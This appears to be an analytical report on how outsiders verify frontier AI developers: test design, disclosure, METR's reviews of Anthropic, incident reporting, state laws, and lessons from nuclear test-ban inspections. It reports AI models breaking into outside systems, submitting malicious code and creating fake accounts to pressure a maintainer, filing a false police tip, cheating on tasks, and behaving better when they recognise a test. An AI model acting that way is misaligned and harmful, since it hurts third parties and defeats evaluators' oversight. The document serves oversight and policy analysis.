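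Evaluators sometimes change these settings on purpose. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tested Claude Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). This is a sensible way to measure what a model can do, but the result does not show how the model behaves with its safeguards on. It would be more worrying if a company tested a model with its filters on and then let its own staff use it without them.

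The model a developer tests can differ from the one it releases, as happened with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. An experimental version tuned for conversation placed high on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The version Meta released to the public placed much lower.

Evaluators want to hide their questions from the developer, who might otherwise train the model to answer them, and the developer wants to keep its weights from the evaluators. The sealed environment that Cankaya designed for re-execution could hold both and release only the score and hashes of the model and the test.

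The test environment also has to keep the model from reaching outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but an evaluation partner's configuration error had given them access. AISI deliberately allowed internet access in its July test, but no longer does so by default.

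### Whether the tests could reveal the danger

With black-box access, an evaluator cannot easily distinguish a weak model from one that is underperforming on purpose. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, tried to address this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning and helped METR conclude that strategic underperformance was unlikely. The AI system also caught GPT-5 cheating in many cases. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. The answers were still OpenAI's own claims, but a false answer to a specific question is harder to excuse than an omission from a general report.

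Tests also become less informative as models improve. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. Developers then have to rely more on subjective evidence, such as surveys of their own staff.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. If it then behaves better than it would in ordinary use, the test overstates its safety. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 20 per cent of runs when it does not recognise a test and in 2 per cent when it does. If it recognises half the tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 11 per cent. If a later version recognises 90 per cent of the tests, they will measure 3.8 per cent, a fall of about two thirds, although the later version is just as dangerous in ordinary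 use.

AISI's July test led to the most detailed study of this problem so far. The institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI says no harm resulted.

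*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the scenario in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A safety test made up only of questions could therefore have missed this behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies.

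Here the model behaved badly while believing it was in a test, which gives a developer an excuse to dismiss the result as something that would never happen in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. The advice seems sound, since Mythos 5's targets in July were real.

Newer Claude models attacked less in the replayed scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of tests explains the drop in attacks. Comparing runs where a model mentions a test with runs where it doesn't would help only partly, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

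### Which results reach the public

A developer can mislead by running many tests and publishing only the best result, even if every number it reports is accurate. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines this practice on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that let some companies test several versions of a model privately and withdraw the scores they did not like. The researchers identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before it released Llama 4. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the analysis, but publishing the best of many scores tends to overstate a model's performance whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

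Suppose a developer submits several versions of a model that all have a true score of 1,200. Each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the developer publishes only the highest score.

| Versions tested | Average published score | Chance that it exceeds 1,215 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 16% |
| 3 | 1,213 | 40% |
| 10 | 1,223 | 82% |
| 27 | 1,230 | 99% |

With 27 tries, the developer gains 30 points from luck alone. On average it will rank above a rival that tested its model only once, even if that model's true score is 1,220. In practice the versions differ, so the top-scoring version may be better than the others, but its score will still usually be too high. Testing the chosen version again on fresh data corrects this. In this example, the second score would average 1,200 however many versions the developer had tried first.

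Safety tests often have no second measurement to check the result against, and the public may not know how many tests a developer ran. Developers could register each test in advance, as with the audits discussed earlier. But registration would not cover engineers' informal trials, which may also uncover serious problems.

Outsiders can see some of what developers leave out. The latest Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Wan and colleagues published in December 2025, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how they build a model, the model itself, and how it is distributed and used. A company earns a point for each item it discloses in enough detail. If a company did not submit its own account, the researchers searched its public documents.

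| Company | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Writer | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| Amazon | 39 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Meta | 31 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| Mistral | 18 |
| Midjourney | 14 |
| xAI | 14 |

The index measures how much companies disclose, not whether their models are safe or their reports accurate. A company gets the same point for publishing a bad test result as for publishing a good one, and it may also get the point if it ran ten tests and described only the best. Finding out which tests a company ran and what they showed requires access to its own records.

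### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR has had more of this access than most outsiders. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies, published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR's series of reviews of Anthropic shows most clearly how access and secrecy affect an outsider's judgement.

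In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in its previous report. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It expected narrower kinds of misalignment to do little harm, and thought that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

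In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review "relatively lightweight" and worked only from the internal version of the report, which contains material omitted from the public version. They could therefore judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion, but they could not search the company's records for evidence the report had left out.

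Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They placed less weight on the safeguards or on the training meant to align the models. This reassurance may not last, because capabilities change with every new model. A more capable successor could have the same safeguards and alignment training and still pose a much higher risk.

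Jurkovic and colleagues nonetheless called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A favourable conclusion is weaker evidence when the methods might miss a high risk, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the risk is high, and that a report finds "low risk" 95 per cent of the time when the risk is low. If the methods would miss a high risk 70 per cent of the time, a finding of "low risk" reduces the outsider's estimate only to about 16 per cent. If they would miss it 10 per cent of the time, the same finding reduces the estimate to less than 3 per cent.

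The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. They led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public report would have been too confident in the monitoring, even though the report contained no false statements. Because of METR, the public now knows that the withheld examples make the monitoring look weaker, but it still cannot judge how serious they are.

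Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions. There is no sign that Anthropic has blocked a review, but even an unused veto weakens this kind of evidence. If a company can block unfavourable reviews and nobody may mention the blocked ones, the published reviews will be more favourable on average than the full set that reviewers wrote.

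The terms have since changed. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), a Japanese news report, says Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

More access has not meant that the public sees more of the evidence. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic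 was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could not publish the evidence, but it had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also listed, as far as it could, the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Such a statement reveals little of what the company wants to keep secret and shows readers how much they are taking on trust.

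The same assessment let METR compare what Anthropic had told the public in August with what it had written internally. Publicly, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the internal version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher, although the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. "Less than 2" would also be true of a speed-up of 1.1, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early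 warning threshold.

Access also lets reviewers find ordinary mistakes. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR also criticised the survey's small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, and it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

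### Incidents that take months to surface

Outsiders can learn about a model from safety tests run before or during its use, and from incidents, which show what it did. But they hear about an incident only if someone notices and reports it.

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three of the four break-ins during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of what its models did. The search missed another set of transcripts in which models had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material that METR, an outside organization, had requested. It contained the fourth incident, which had happened about seven months earlier, in January.

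Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the four known incidents and no others as severe. Random checks of Claude's work would be unlikely to find any incidents it missed. If ten remained among the flagged transcripts, a random sample of 3,000 would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of including one.

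The people affected by an incident may not notice it either. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic detected the false tip more than two months later and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police then found the message in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

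The tip did little damage, but the police had no way of knowing that an AI had sent it, so only Anthropic's records could reveal what had happened. A safeguard can fail unnoticed for even longer. The August risk report disclosed that one of Anthropic's classifiers, the automatic filters that look for dangerous requests, had an eleven-month gap in its coverage of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and a deadline for reporting incidents does not help when the developer does not know about the failure.

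### What state law requires

Three American states have turned parts of this voluntary reporting into legal duties. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers.

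SB 53 lets companies redact their documents to protect trade secrets or security, though they must describe the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Incident reports go to the state's emergency services office and are exempt from public records requests. The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers, for example, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The false police tip would probably not qualify. The law doesn't require an independent audit, so the state mostly depends on the company's account or on a whistleblower.

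New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation reach $1 million, less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company the law covers. The shorter deadline should help once a company knows about an incident, but it would not have shortened the weeks in which nobody had noticed one. Like California, New York leaves companies to test their own models and does not require an annual independent audit of the results.

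Illinois goes further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which imposes similar duties from the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Until then, outsiders will still rely on companies' own statements and whatever access the companies choose to grant. A yearly audit may also come too late for a model that a company builds, uses internally and replaces between audits.

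An auditor's findings will depend on what the company has promised. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for writing a "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its main safety policy and has no binding provisions on the models it uses internally. It also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin's description is right, an auditor who checked only whether Anthropic was following that framework could report no violations without learning how the company uses its most capable models.

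## Judging an ambiguous finding

When inspectors re-run a workload and the result does not match the record, they cannot tell why from the mismatch alone. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* gives three possibilities: a covert violation, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory, or checking software that misjudged an unusual case. Baker and colleagues list other innocent causes. For example, some models send a request through different parts of the network depending on which other requests arrive with it, so re-running that request alone may give a different answer. Memory errors are rare on any one device, with the higher of two estimates at up to about 30 per billion hours of running time. But a fleet of 200,000 chips runs for a combined 4.8 million hours a day, so at that rate it would have about one error a week.

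People also make mistakes, such as logging a job under the wrong type of chip. Sometimes the dispute is about how to apply a rule. An auditor and a company may agree on what a project involved but disagree about whether it was safety research.

The cause of an ambiguous finding matters because a fault needs repair, a disputed definition needs negotiation, and a violation needs a penalty. Cankaya, who designed the system, warns that the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every bug as a deliberate breach, but that cheating becomes less risky if the verifier accepts malfunction as an excuse too readily.

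### Why most alarms are false

Suppose inspectors check 1,000 sites, two of which are cheating. Their check catches 80 per cent of cheats and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest sites. On average, it will flag 1.6 of the cheats and about 10 of the 998 honest sites, so only about 14 per cent of the roughly 12 alarms will be real. The check is fairly accurate, but most alarms are false because honest sites far outnumber cheats.

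A second check with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged sites, can change this greatly. It helps less if the two checks go wrong for the same reasons.

| Second check | Cheats still flagged | Honest sites still flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 10 | 14% |
| Independent of the first | 1.3 | 0.1 | 93% |
| Repeats half of the first check's false alarms | 1.3 | 5 | 20% |
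| Repeats all of them | 1.3 | 10 | 11% |

In the last case the second check does harm, because it clears some cheating sites and no honest ones. This could happen if inspectors re-ran a workload on two computers but gave both the same faulty record of the software version. Staff interviews would be unlikely to fail for that reason.

With an independent second check, inspectors catch 64 per cent of cheats instead of 80, because a site must now fail both checks. They could instead investigate any site that fails either check, which would catch 96 per cent of cheats but flag about 20 honest sites. Cankaya wants engineers to test the system before the agreement starts, to learn which false alarms are typical and where they come from. Without such tests, nobody would know which row of the table applied.

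No one knows in advance that two sites in 1,000 are cheating. A government that suspects 100 of the 1,000 are cheating would consider the first alarm 90 per cent likely to be real. Two governments can therefore agree on how accurate a check is and still draw opposite conclusions from the same alarm.

### From a query to a consequence

A single alarm proves little, so the parties need to agree beforehand on how to respond to one. Cankaya asks for a procedure in which the inspected party discloses more at each stage until the investigators can attribute the anomaly to error or malice. The procedure below draws on options that Baker and colleagues describe. The durations are invented, except for the last, which is the two months a country needs to restart its own programme in one version of Gan's model of a pause.

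| Step | What happens | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The operator explains the anomaly | 1 |
| More records | Inspectors check a larger sample of the site's workloads | 3 |
| Managed access | People examine sensitive material within agreed limits | 6 |
| Outside panel | Specialists whom both sides accept weigh the evidence | 6 |
| Finding | The monitoring body rules on the cause | 3 |
| Consequence | Inspections increase, trade privileges lapse, or the other side restarts its programme | 9 |

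Most alarms should end at one of the first two steps. *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* (Gallagher 2019) describes how the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin saw compliance disputes as a continuation of the original negotiation, in which the parties keep discussing what the rules mean, why someone may have broken them and how to put things right. Larger samples take more of the operator's time and money, which also gives it a reason to keep its records in order. For managed access, Baker and colleagues would start with the inspected party's own employees and let the verifier read the code only as a last resort.

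The whole procedure takes 28 weeks, or about 6.4 months. In Gan's example, the response window is 12 months at the start of the pause, so inspectors would have to raise the alarm within 5.6 months of the start of a breakout. A year into the pause, they would have 2.2 months. After two years, the window is 5.7 months, and the procedure would be too slow even if the alarm came on the first day of the breakout. The violator could have trained and copied the model before inspectors reached a correct finding, and Daley describes a finding that late as information rather than a warning.

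Real disputes can take much longer than 28 weeks. New Paradigms Forum's *The Politics of Arms Control* reports more than 30 meetings with senior Russian officials, from 2013 onwards, about Russia's compliance with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The meetings did not bring Russia back into compliance.

The verifier can gain time by acting before it is sure. Baker and colleagues suggest that in extreme cases it could demand that the inspected party switch off the suspect machines during the investigation. In the example of 1,000 sites, doing this after every first alarm would stop about six honest sites for each cheat. It would be worthwhile only if the benefit of stopping a violation were more than six times the harm of stopping an honest site. That may be true of a training run that could give its owner a lasting lead, but hardly of a small reporting error. A pause also wouldn't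 stop work on undeclared chips, and a rival could raise doubtful alarms to slow a competitor down. Still, it seems reasonable to require less evidence for a short pause than for a penalty, because the parties can reverse a pause.

A violator benefits from every week of delay, and it can cause delay by blaming a malfunction, answering each question as late as the rules allow, and disputing the choice of experts. Fixed deadlines would limit this, especially if the agreement treated a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself, an option that Baker and colleagues mention. The verifier should also count the excuses. If false alarms are independent, an honest site that inspectors check every month has an 11 per cent chance of at least one in a year, but only a 0.6 per cent chance of two or more. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that nobody can build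 up a serious violation out of many doubtful ones. However, these would sometimes penalise an honest operator with unreliable equipment.

### Three inspections or seven

In the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States demanded seven, which shows how hard it is to agree on inspections even when both sides want a treaty. Neither side had settled science for telling secret underground tests from earthquakes. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, recount that in late 1958 US Air Force analysts concluded that far more Soviet earthquakes resembled explosions than experts had thought. Soviet negotiators rightly challenged the figures, but the analysis was so secret that it took years for anyone to find the error. In 1962 an American research programme, Project VELA, showed that fewer earthquakes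 could be mistaken for explosions. Soviet officials took this as proof that inspections were unnecessary, while Kennedy's advisers still thought inspections were needed to deter cheating.

The United States first demanded about 20 inspections a year, a fifth of the unidentified tremors. It lowered the demand to between eight and ten, and then to seven. In January 1963 Kennedy privately authorised his negotiator to settle for five. Khrushchev wrote that he was accepting an American offer of two to four, but the diplomat who had supposedly made the offer denied it. The later figures seem to have come more from bargaining than from seismology. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev that the gap between three and seven reflected "two different lines of reasoning" but should not be impossible to close, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department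 of State to the Embassy* (1963).

American officials disagreed even about how many tremors were suspicious. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963), the heads of the armed services, counted about 150 a year. They refused to exclude any, even in the Arctic, because exempting a region would encourage the Soviet Union to test there. Four days later, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963), Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, put the number at about 60 and thought six inspections, or eight to ten, would be enough.

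The number of suspicious tremors matters as much as the number of inspections. Suppose five of the suspicious tremors in a year are secret tests and inspectors choose at random which tremors to investigate. The chance that they choose at least one test is as follows.

| Inspections a year | 60 suspicious tremors | 150 suspicious tremors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23% | 10% |
| 7 | 47% | 22% |

Three inspections on McNamara's count are therefore slightly better than seven on the Chiefs'. Intelligence could help inspectors choose the right tremor, but that was only part of the problem. *Memorandum from Col. Smith to Gen. Taylor, February 18*, written for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, multiplied four probabilities: that instruments would register a test, and that inspectors would select it, search the right area, and find evidence there. The chance of discovering a violation was one in 100 with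 five inspections a year and fairly conservative assumptions, and three in 100 with six inspections and more generous assumptions.

Some officials replied that secret underground tests could not alter the military balance. Smith wrote that if this was true, the United States needed no inspections at all, and the Soviet Union was right that the demand for them was more political than technical.

A compromise on the number of inspections might not have saved the treaty, because the two sides also had not agreed on how inspections would work. Khrushchev also feared what inspectors would see, recalling in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". When the final talks opened in July, he withdrew even the offer of two or three inspections, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, and the negotiators turned to a treaty that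 did not ban underground tests.

### Who decides how much doubt is acceptable

Gallagher, a political scientist who has studied test-ban verification since the 1980s, argues that no measurement can establish how much verification is enough, because the answer depends on beliefs about the rival's intentions, the value of the weapons and the prospects for cooperation. The parties can settle it only politically. Gallagher's *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990) found that states agreed on verification when the most influential players wanted a treaty and believed that workable checks would not cost too much.

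The Joint Chiefs took the opposite view, that a treaty should ban only tests the detection system could detect, because a ban on smaller ones would be an "unpoliced moratorium". The equivalent for AI would be to prohibit only training runs large enough for the verifier to notice. This rule is attractive because an honest country never gives up something its rival can secretly keep. The limited treaty came close to it, since it banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where countries could monitor one another without inspectors. But Burr and Montford point out that underground tests then became routine and both superpowers went on developing new weapons.

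Setting a detection limit also requires judgement. The American network could detect tremors down to about magnitude 4.0. That corresponded to an explosion of one kiloton in granite, but perhaps 50 to 100 kilotons in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock (an effect called decoupling). The choice between these figures depends on how hard the rival would try to hide a test. Daley notes that opponents of a ban assumed decoupling would be easy, while supporters stressed its difficulty and the consequences of being caught. Gallagher therefore has the stronger argument, but science still sets limits, since no political settlement could have made that network detect a one-kiloton explosion in loose soil.

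Opponents of an agreement can exploit this doubt as easily as violators can, by treating any remaining uncertainty as disqualifying. *The politics of verification* (1993) argues that opponents of a test ban delayed a complete ban by presenting real uncertainties in seismic monitoring as a fatal flaw. Gallagher writes that some Reagan administration officials insisted on inspections because they were confident the Soviet Union would refuse. The standard can also change with the party in power. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which supports arms control treaties, cites a report that many Republican senators judged President Obama's New START treaty by a markedly different standard from the one they had applied to George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty.

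People can make strict demands in good faith, however. Reagan hoped that Soviet leaders would accept inspections, and in the 1987 missile treaty they did. One way to tell whether critics are acting in good faith is to ask them, before any dispute arises, what evidence would satisfy them.

Better instruments have not ended disputes over suspected nuclear tests, but the disputes are now about smaller explosions. In February 2026 an American official said that a magnitude 2.75 tremor on 22 June 2020 was almost certainly an explosion at China's Lop Nur test site (WBHM, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*), and that China had used decoupling to hide it (ThePrint). The CTBTO (2026), which runs the global monitoring network, can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. It had recorded two much smaller tremors, 12 seconds apart, and could not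 confidently determine their cause from its data alone. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) places them well over 100 kilometres from the test site. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing to support or disprove the charge.

A weak seismic signal could come from a muffled explosion or a small earthquake. AI inspectors would face the same difficulty if a data centre's power readings were slightly higher than expected, which could be due to hidden work or an inaccurate estimate of the declared work.

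Daley suggests testing such doubts before anyone uses them to argue a case. The parties would agree on which kinds of evasion to consider, disclose who pays for the tests, have independent teams repeat them, and state the margins of error. If the methods had to stay secret, a panel with security clearance could publish only its conclusions and how uncertain they were. This would work only if both sides trusted the panel, but doing without independent review has a poor record. Independent scientists with access to the Air Force's data might have found the mistake about Soviet earthquakes while it still affected the talks.

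## Setting up a shared monitoring body

A monitoring body, like a panel of experts, is easier to trust if both sides agree, before any dispute, who will sit on it, who will pay for it and what it can see. Its founders have to make several decisions, and somebody stands to gain from less honest measurement in each: who belongs, who owns the instruments, who sees the raw data, who appoints and pays the inspectors, who rules on their findings, what the body publishes, and who responds to violations.

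### Five proposals

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021), an early proposal, urged each government to build its own capacity to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society. Officials would begin with small pilot projects, follow research progress, and test systems already in use, so that they depended less on what companies chose to tell them. Clark had co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies whose systems these officials would measure. A government can start this work without a treaty, but a rival state has no reason to accept the results.

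In Daley's agreement, the United States and China would jointly run the secretariat. It would have access only to narrowly specified parts of the records that national law required companies to keep. In practice, it would also need help from other states that host chips or sell computing power.

MIRI's draft treaty would create a much more powerful inspectorate than Daley's secretariat, because the treaty aims to stop the development of superintelligence, while the secretariat would only give warning. Developers would report every training run above 10²² operations and submit the code, and inspectors would check that it used only approved methods. MIRI also suggests placing a few American and Chinese auditors inside companies that used to do frontier research, to confirm that these companies now only build products.

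The AI Futures Project's Plan A relies on mutual transparency, in which the United States and China show each other what their AI projects are doing. Direct access is quick because the evidence doesn't have to pass through a committee. But each government keeps what it has learned if the agreement collapses.

The last model already exists. Ten governments' AI institutes test models together in a network that has no power to inspect anyone.

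| Proposal | Members | Who receives the evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government monitoring | One country at a time | That country's officials | Rivals have no reason to believe the results |
| Joint secretariat | The United States and China, with help from others | The secretariat, in narrow form | Leaves doubt that opponents can exploit |
| Treaty inspectorate | A coalition of states | The inspectorate, which passes it on to the United States and China | Exposes the most secrets |
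| Mutual transparency | The United States and China | Each other | No neutral party to settle a dispute |
| Network of institutes | Ten members, without China | The institutes that take part | No right to inspect |

### Members and instruments

A country that hosts leading AI companies is hard to trust as an inspector, because it could go easy on its own companies or use visits to learn a rival's methods. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* therefore argues that countries without frontier laboratories, such as Australia, should help to build and run the verification system. It concedes that Beijing would not see an American ally as neutral. Australia's case for the role is that it has little to gain from the secrets it might learn and no leading AI company to protect. Those qualities make it better suited to checking a count of chips than to settling a dispute between the United States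 and China.

Adding members makes a monitoring body more legitimate but also easier to paralyse. The nuclear test ban negotiations worked by consensus, so in 1996 a single state could block the text indefinitely. Australia got round this by taking the draft straight to the UN General Assembly. A monitoring body that required unanimity for each inspection would let any member block inspections of itself.

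The owner of a monitoring instrument can switch it off. Under the test-ban treaty, countries run the monitoring stations on their own soil and send the readings to Vienna. After an explosion at a Russian missile testing site in August 2019, several Russian stations that look for radioactive particles stopped sending data. Russian officials said that sending it was voluntary because the treaty had not taken legal effect. An AI agreement would have the same problem with power meters and network taps that belong to the data centre's owner. The parties could treat an unexplained gap in the data as grounds for an immediate visit, so that switching off an instrument would gain the owner little time. Instruments that belong to the verifier avoid this problem but renew fears of spying, which is why the design with network taps gives each side a copy of what the tap sends.

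### Who sees the raw data

Intelligence agencies want raw data because it may show things that a summary leaves out, including things that have nothing to do with the agreement. Smaller members want it because otherwise they have to take the great powers' word. The inspected party wants as few people as possible to see it. If each member government had a 2 per cent chance a year of leaking what it receives, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 4 per cent with two members, 18 per cent with ten and 64 per cent with fifty.

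The test-ban organisation shares its raw readings with every member, which works because a record of ground tremors reveals little beyond the tremors themselves. Records of AI workloads reveal much more, so giving all members equal access to them would be a mistake. Members could instead have equal rights to question the AI monitoring body's methods and to send their own experts to watch it work.

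A body that saw everything would also be dangerous. It would hold the methods of every leading laboratory, perhaps the messages of millions of users, and the names of people who had reported their employers. A government that gained control of it could spy on competitors or persecute critics. Leaving the data with the inspected party and giving the body only hashes removes much of this danger, but hashes can't replace the monitoring of people. MIRI's idea of tracking where a few hundred key researchers work requires a list of those researchers, which a government could use to pressure them. The power to track researchers needs legal limits, such as an expiry date and a right to appeal to a court, but those limits would be weakest in the countries where abuse is most likely.

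### Who appoints and pays the inspectors

Inspected parties prefer inspectors who know less. Nuclear safeguards agreements let a state refuse individual inspectors, and in September 2023 Iran used this right to bar several of the most experienced ones. An AI monitoring body could limit how many inspectors each party may refuse a year and publish how many each has refused.

Inspectors who stay in one place may become too friendly with the people they inspect. The United States keeps two government inspectors at every nuclear power plant, a precedent MIRI cites for auditors inside AI companies. The government reassigns these inspectors after a fixed number of years. But an auditor who leaves an AI company takes valuable knowledge with them, and their most likely next employer is another AI company.

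The best evidence on how to pay inspectors comes from audits of factory pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, large polluting plants had to commission a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system in a two-year experiment on 473 plants. About half the plants stayed under the old rules. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff then repeated the measurements at a random sample of these plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

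Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. A suspicious number of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (about a fifth of the typical spread between plants), and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly only under the new one, so they already knew how to measure accurately.

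An auditor that depends on a company for future fees has a financial reason to hide its violations. Suppose the auditor expects to keep a client for five years at $100,000 a year, and would lose the client by reporting a violation. Reporting it would then cost the auditor $500,000. If one in ten false reports is discovered, the penalty for lying has to exceed $5 million to make lying unprofitable. If clients are instead assigned at random each year, the auditor loses nothing by being honest, and even a small penalty is enough unless the company offers a bribe.

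The conflict of interest carries over to AI companies directly, even where no money changes hands. Evaluators such as METR depend on access, and the company decides whom to let in. The remedy carries over less well:

- A second engineer can measure the same chimney again. The same is true of chip counts and compute records, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is safe, and neither reading is the "true" one.
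- Gujarat had hundreds of plants, so false readings showed up as a pattern. Six companies are too few for that.
- An AI evaluator needs weeks to learn how a company works. Reassigning evaluators every year throws much of that knowledge away, and few organisations are qualified to take over.
- The regulator in Gujarat had legal power over the plants. An honest report to a body without such power may change nothing.

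The experiment also changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without the central pool or the repeat measurements. It is still much stronger evidence than any available on AI audits, and it seems safe to conclude that a company should not choose who audits its compute figures.

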